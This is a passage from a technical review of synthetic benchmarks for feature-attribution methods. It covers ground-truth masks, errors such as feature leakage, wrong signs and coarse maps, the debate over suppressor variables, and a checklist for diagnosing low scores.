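Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues worried that a few hand-written formulas could bias the results, so they generated ten random formulas for each number of variables from three to ten. They did this once with only AND and OR, and once with NOT and XOR as well. For each formula, they trained a network with twelve inputs to 100% accuracy and explained its output for all 4,096 rows.

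They measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attributions and the exact responsibilities. It compares two sets of scores that each add up to 1. It is 0 if the sets are identical, and its maximum is 1 with base-2 logarithms. On this scale, the ten-feature attribution has a divergence of 0.22 from equal responsibility for features 1 to 4. The table gives each method's average divergence, so lower is better.

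| Method | AND and OR, 3 variables | AND and OR, 10 variables | With NOT and XOR, 3 variables | With NOT and XOR, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Gradient | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
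| InputXGradient | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.342 |

B-ReX, the replicators' own method, did best for every formula size, but it uses the same definition of importance as the ground truth, which is responsibility. It divides the features into groups and hides some of their values to find k, the smallest number of other groups that have to change before a given group becomes decisive. It gives that group a score of 1/(k + 1), then repeats the process within each group. Its low divergence is good evidence that it approximates responsibility well, but not that responsibility is better than other definitions of importance.

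Methods that define importance differently from responsibility would get a positive divergence even if they made no errors. In the loan example, responsibility gives each feature a quarter of the total, and the exact Shapley values diverge from that by 0.09. Some of the gap between B-ReX and the Shapley methods therefore reflects a difference in definition. The rest may come from sampling error, which Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues think is especially harmful with XOR, because the same input can raise or lower the result depending on the other inputs.

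Scaling the responsibilities to add up to 1 also removes a distinction they were meant to capture. Each input has a responsibility of 1 in (True AND True) and 0.5 in (True OR True), but after scaling, each gets 0.5 in both formulas. Shapley values relative to (False, False) are also 0.5 in both. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* describes this as a general weakness of Shapley values, which do not separate what a feature contributes alone from what it duplicates or contributes jointly with others. To test whether a method recognises redundancy, researchers should compare unscaled scores, or remove the features individually and together.

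#### Responsibility in the rule and in the model

Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues assume that features can vary independently, and acknowledge that this may not hold for other tables. If column B is a copy of column A and the label rule is "label = A", B has a responsibility of zero under the rule, although an accurate model may use only B. Grading by the label rule therefore handles overdetermination but not redundant cues, for which a researcher has to compute the grades from the trained model. This takes a lot of computation, because exact responsibilities generally require a search that grows exponentially with the number of features.

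Biradar and colleagues did compute their scores from the model. To mislead SHAP, they used data on criminal defendants to build a classifier that relied on race for ordinary inputs and on two artificial features for unusual ones. SHAP ranked race first for 42% of the defendants, whereas the responsibility index ranked it first or joint first for 95%. However, the index also ranked each artificial feature first or joint first for about 61%, probably because its rationales have to hold for every combination of feature values, including the unusual ones where the artificial features decide the output. Restricting the calculation to inputs that can occur, as Gorji and Rubin do, should reduce this effect.

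## Reading the errors that a benchmark exposes

A low score means that an attribution and a mask disagree. The attribution method may be the cause, but the model, the mask or the measure could also be. The kind of error helps to narrow down the cause, because each kind has different possible explanations.

### Attribution on an uninformative region

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made each BlockMNIST image by stacking two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square patch with diagonal lines, whatever the label. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. If each block counts as one feature, the digit block is the only rationale.

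The networks reached 99.99% test accuracy, and setting the whole patch to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet six attribution methods highlighted the patch as well as the digit: gradients, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and occlusion.

In a control dataset where the digit was always at the top, the gradient maps highlighted the digit and left the patch dark. The other methods did the same, except that layer-wise relevance propagation still marked the patch for one of the two networks. Shah and colleagues concluded that a map for one image also highlights places where other images contain the evidence, and they called this feature leakage.

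For example, suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the other nine are zero. The model f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ is always right, but its gradient is 1 at each of the first five positions, wherever the signal is. Shah and colleagues proved that a very wide network with one hidden layer can behave this way even if it separates the classes by the largest possible margin.

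The gradient correctly shows that a change at any of the five positions would change this model's output, but a user usually wants to know which part of this input affected the output. Multiplying the gradient by the input identifies that part here, because four of the five positions are zero. It helps less with BlockMNIST, where the patch has non-zero pixels.

It is also unclear how much of the leakage is an error. Zeroing the patch left the predicted class unchanged, but it may have changed the score behind the prediction, which is what the gradient maps explain. Shah and colleagues also trained networks to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. The gradient maps of these networks highlighted only the digit. A gradient is an exact calculation, so this difference must come from the networks.

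### Attribution on the wrong objects

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, tested whether methods still work when a model combines several objects. Their black images of 64 by 64 pixels contain up to three white objects at random positions: a letter (A or B), a 10 by 10 box and a 4 by 4 box. They used seven label rules, two simple ones based on a single object and five complex ones based on several. One complex rule gives label 1 only if both boxes are present. In the other four, one box determines which other object matters.

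Kim and colleagues checked each network's accuracy separately on every combination of objects. They then measured mass accuracy, the share of attribution that falls on the relevant objects, and counted more than half as a success. Under the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but gradient maps, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Adding an irrelevant object lowered the share on the relevant one. Under the complex rules, even the better methods, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, barely reached half on average. With one exception, no method passed on every combination of objects for any complex rule.

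The main failure was assigning attribution to irrelevant objects. For example, under one rule the letter matters only if the large box is absent. Most methods passed when the small box was the only box, but all of them failed when the large box was present, which made the letter irrelevant. This would happen if the letter received most of the attribution in every image.

The test is less suited to finding missing parts, because mass accuracy does not penalise omissions. Kim and colleagues also used intersection over union, which they calculated by selecting as many top-ranked pixels as the relevant objects contain. If the boxes are solid, they cover 100 and 16 pixels. A map that marks the whole large box but puts its other 16 pixels on the background misses the small box entirely, yet it scores 100/132 = 0.76, well above their threshold of 0.5. Scoring each object separately would reveal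 the omission.

Some of the apparent errors may also come from the masks. Suppose that when the small box is present, the label is 1 if the large box is also present, and when the small box is absent, the label is 1 for B and 0 for A. In an image with both boxes and a B, the two boxes are enough to determine the label, but so are the large box and the B, because the label is then 1 with or without the small box. Kim and colleagues count attribution on the letter in this image as misplaced. All four rules of this type have the same problem. The rule that requires both boxes does not have it for images labelled 1, and all but one of the methods failed on some of those images too.

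### The wrong sign

In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a network to decide whether circles or squares cover more of an image. Each image is 65 by 65 pixels, with value 1 on the shapes and 0 elsewhere. The network trained on 450,000 images and reached just over 99% accuracy on another 50,000. Relative to a blank image, pixels of the type of shape that covers more area should get positive attribution, and pixels of the other type should get negative attribution.

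The table gives the approximate correlation with this ground truth in their example images.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, combined rules | 0.8–0.9 |
| Integrated gradients, InputXGradient, DeepSHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, positive contributions only | 0.1–0.2 |

The last method found all the shapes but gave them the same sign, which alone can explain its low correlation. In one example, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle covers 180. A map with the value 1 on all 450 pixels and 0 elsewhere has a correlation of 0.19 with a ground truth of 1 on the squares and −1 on the circle. The same map would get a perfect score for mass accuracy if that metric ignored the sign.

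The error comes from the method's formula. At each layer, the formula divides the output score among the inputs in proportion to their positive contributions, so every pixel gets the same sign as the output. The version with combined rules uses this formula only in the convolutional layers and did much better on the same network, so the network is not the cause.

In a second experiment, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that the shapes became 0 and the background −1, and adjusted the network to give exactly the same predictions. Integrated gradients and InputXGradient then wrongly gave the inside of the shapes no attribution. InputXGradient always assigns zero to a pixel with the value zero, and so does integrated gradients when its baseline is zero. After the shift, that baseline is an image filled with shape pixels instead of a blank one. Setting it to −1 would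 restore the original comparison with a blank image for integrated gradients.

### Maps too coarse for small objects

Domeniconi and colleagues made some of the shapes in their picture-book scenes very small to challenge class activation maps. A coarse grid limits the score of even a perfect map. On a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. If a 16 by 16 square lies inside one cell, a map that highlights only that cell has a mass accuracy of 256/1,024 = 25%. On a 56 by 56 grid, a map that highlights only the cells the square touches has a mass accuracy of at least 64%.

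A simple control is to reduce the mask to the method's grid, enlarge it again, and score the result as if it were an attribution. If a method scores close to this control, it locates the right region and only lacks resolution.

Maps from earlier layers have a finer grid but are often noisy and less specific to the class. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore multiply the maps from an early layer and all later ones, so a pixel scores high only if its value is high in every map. On ordinary photographs, this raised the average ARCC score of one type of map from 0.37 to 0.51 for ResNet18 but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 for Swin-Tiny, a small transformer. Multiplication also cannot restore an object missing from one of the maps.

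### Failures on non-linear rules

*XAI-TRIS*, by Clark and colleagues, compares one linear task with three non-linear ones. All use a T-shaped and an L-shaped figure made of four blocks, on images of 64 by 64 pixels:

- Linear: the program adds a T at the top left for one class and an L at the bottom right for the other.
- Multiplicative: the shapes are in the same places, but the program multiplies the background by them.
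- Moving: the single shape can be anywhere and can rotate.
- XOR: every image has both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match.

The results varied more on the non-linear tasks, and no method was best overall. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to ignore distracting features, did well on the linear task, poorly on moving shapes and best of all on XOR. Clark and colleagues observe that these two methods tend to mark the shapes of both classes. This is correct for XOR, because both shapes are always present and relevant. For the same reason, an edge detector outperformed nearly all the methods on XOR images with smooth noise.

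The shapes were more visible in some tasks than in others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of non-linearity. With smooth noise, the shape's weight in the image was 0.02 in the linear task and 0.375 in the task with moving shapes, which were also half as thick. Keeping visibility constant would show how much the rule itself matters, although some networks might then fail to learn the harder rules.

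Most methods also did worse with smooth noise than with independent noise in each pixel. Clark and colleagues attribute this to suppressor variables, but researchers disagree about whether these variables cause errors at all.

### Suppressor variables

A suppressor variable carries no information about the label by itself but helps a model remove noise from another feature. In a photograph, the background can indicate the lighting, which a model can use to correct the object's brightness. In smooth noise, a pixel next to the shape indicates how bright the background is underneath the shape.

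In the simplest example, let the label s be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let d be independent noise. The features are x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d. The second feature is independent of s, so a model given only x₂ can do no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ = s, so a model that subtracts x₂ from x₁ is always right.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed a version in which the noise in the two features is correlated rather than identical. Suppose the noise has a variance of 0.8 in x₁ and 0.5 in x₂, with a correlation of 0.8. The best classifier that uses only x₁ is right 87% of the time, compared with 97% for the best one that uses both features. The second classifier's weights are almost equal in size, at 1 and −1.01.

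Formulas have been derived for the importance that several methods give to x₂. This importance is non-zero for gradients and for permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the loss of accuracy. It is zero for the activation pattern, which is the covariance between each feature and the model's output. For example, the model x₁ − x₂ outputs s, which has zero covariance with x₂ because s and d are independent.

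The table shows the attributions for this simple model when s = 1 and d = −0.5, so x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = −0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, and mass accuracy uses absolute values.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Mass accuracy, mask {x₁} | Mass accuracy, mask {x₁, x₂} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 50% | 100% |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| Shapley values, independent draws | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
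| Shapley values, conditional draws | 0.73 | 0.27 | 73% | 100% |
| Activation pattern | 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

#### Is attribution to a suppressor an error?

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. Their example is a disease marker whose normal level differs between the sexes, although the disease is equally common in both. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by correcting for sex. A doctor who sees a high attribution for sex may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

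The opposing view is that the attribution is correct because the model does use sex. In the simple model, raising x₂ by 1 lowers the output by 1. In the version with correlated noise, replacing x₂ with random values from the same distribution would reduce the classifier's accuracy from 97% to 81%. An engineer who relied on the activation pattern would not learn that a broken x₂ sensor could cause this drop in accuracy.

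Wilming and colleagues accept that the model uses x₂. They distinguish the features related to the label, {x₁}, from those that influence the model, {x₁, x₂}. The dispute is about which set an attribution should recover. A scientist looking for signs of a disease needs the data-side set, {x₁}. Explaining how a particular model reached its output requires the model-side ground truth, which includes x₂, so a benchmark of fidelity should not count attribution to x₂ as an error.

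The choice of definition also matters for the data. The two features together determine s, and changing either one alone can reverse s, so {x₁, x₂} is the only minimal sufficient set. The uniqueness test would therefore put x₂ in the mask. Strictly requiring each feature to be statistically related to the label also fails for XOR, where neither input alone is related to it. Clark and colleagues avoid this problem in *XAI-TRIS* by also accepting features associated with the label by construction.

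#### Work since 2025

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the activation pattern to single predictions of non-linear models. Its method, PatternLocal, fits a simple linear model around one input, as LIME does, then converts that model's weights to reduce the influence of suppressors. PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on *XAI-TRIS*. This is good evidence that it finds features related to the label, but it does not show that PatternLocal describes the model better, because the benchmark's masks exclude suppressors.

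Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use causal knowledge instead. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, and the measured glucose level is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten in grams, and Y is 1 for diabetes and 0 otherwise. The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. For a glucose level of 129, the probability of diabetes is 91% after 35 grams of carbohydrate but only 0.3% after 85 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. Ordinary Shapley values based on conditional draws therefore make carbohydrates look protective.

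The causal version measures how much information a feature gives about the label when the other features are set from outside rather than observed. If someone sets the glucose level directly, it no longer depends on diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrates give no information about diabetes and get a score of zero. This is the right answer to the medical question, but a patient who wants to know why the estimated risk is so low needs to hear about the breakfast. The method also requires a causal diagram, which the maker of a synthetic dataset knows but users of real data often do not.

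Martin and Haufe reject the simpler solution of scoring each feature on its own, because some features are informative only in combination. Their example, the product of two fair coin tosses coded 0 and 1, does not show this, because each toss alone carries some information about the product. Coding the tosses as −1 and 1 corrects the example.

In *Feature salience*, Clark and colleagues apply the distinction to watermarks. A watermark can get a high attribution whether the model uses it as a suppressor or as a shortcut to the class. Training a model on the watermark alone would help tell the two apart, because a pure suppressor gives only chance accuracy.

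The maker of a benchmark can avoid the dispute by drawing the noise in the planted region independently of the rest of the input, so that no feature outside the region can help the model cancel that noise. If the noise is correlated with the rest of the input, the mask used to test fidelity must include any suppressors the model uses.

### Finding the cause of a low score

A researcher should rule out the other causes before blaming the method, in the order shown here.

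| Check | What to do | Results that reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the model rely only on the planted feature? | Replace the planted feature, then separately redraw everything else. Record the output that the method explains. | Replacing the feature hardly changes the output, or redrawing the rest changes it considerably. Different kinds of methods agree on a region outside the mask. |
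| 2. Is there a second rationale? | Run the uniqueness test on the low-scoring inputs. Remove features one at a time and together. | Low scores are concentrated in inputs that fail the test. Equally accurate networks trained from different seeds get different maps. Removing two features changes the output, but removing either one does not. |
| 3. Are the measure and the baselines suitable? | Try another measure and another reference input. Score the mask at the method's resolution, and score random, centre and edge maps. | The ranking of methods changes with the measure. A different reference input removes the error. Scores rise with the size of the object. Simple maps do as well as real attributions. |
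| 4. Is the method wrong? | Compare the attribution with the measured effect of changing each part, using the change that the method is meant to describe. | The attribution contradicts the measured effects, while another method with the same aim matches them on the same model and inputs. |

The errors described above stop at different checks. Leakage in BlockMNIST stays at the first check until someone measures how the patch affects the score. The lower scores with smooth noise in *XAI-TRIS* also stay there, because the networks may really use the background. The images with both boxes and a B fail the second check. Coarse maps and the shifted pixel values belong to the third. The wrong signs found by Mamalakis and colleagues reach the fourth, because a closely related method did well on the same network and the formula explains the error.

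An input can have more than one problem, so it helps to repeat the test after each correction. If a correction only partly improves the score, the remaining checks still apply.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score applies only to the kind of input, model and rule that was tested. The control for BlockMNIST differs from the main dataset only in that the digit's position is fixed, and there gradient maps highlighted only the digit. A researcher who had tested only the control would have missed the leakage that occurs in BlockMNIST.

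Natural images can be harder too. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst results fell far below the study's threshold, even under the simple rules. The researchers suggest that synthetic scores are a rough upper limit on performance in more realistic settings. This is plausible for similar tasks, but one set of backgrounds can't establish it generally.

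Shah and colleagues also tested gradient maps on ordinary photographs. They kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest, and trained new networks on what was left. On two sets of photographs, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave better accuracy when less than about 40% of the pixels were kept. Because the accuracy was measured on new networks, this is only indirect evidence about what the original network used.

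A network's depth can also affect how accurate its attribution maps are. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network almost twice as deep to count atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of water vapour, in simulated weather maps. The attribution maps from integrated gradients and InputXGradient, which had been fairly accurate for circles and squares, were too noisy to support firm conclusions. Depth may not be the only reason, because the task had only 2,370 training images and the network was right just 62% of the time. All the networks in these studies are far smaller than today's large language models.

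The model's reasoning may also be more complex than the planted rule. Several methods in the study by Kim and colleagues passed when one object determined the label but failed when two or three did. A user of a real model does not know in advance how many features it combines, and the maps may not reveal this. Integrated gradients was one of the best methods in that study, but its maps highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not tell from them which rule the network had learned.
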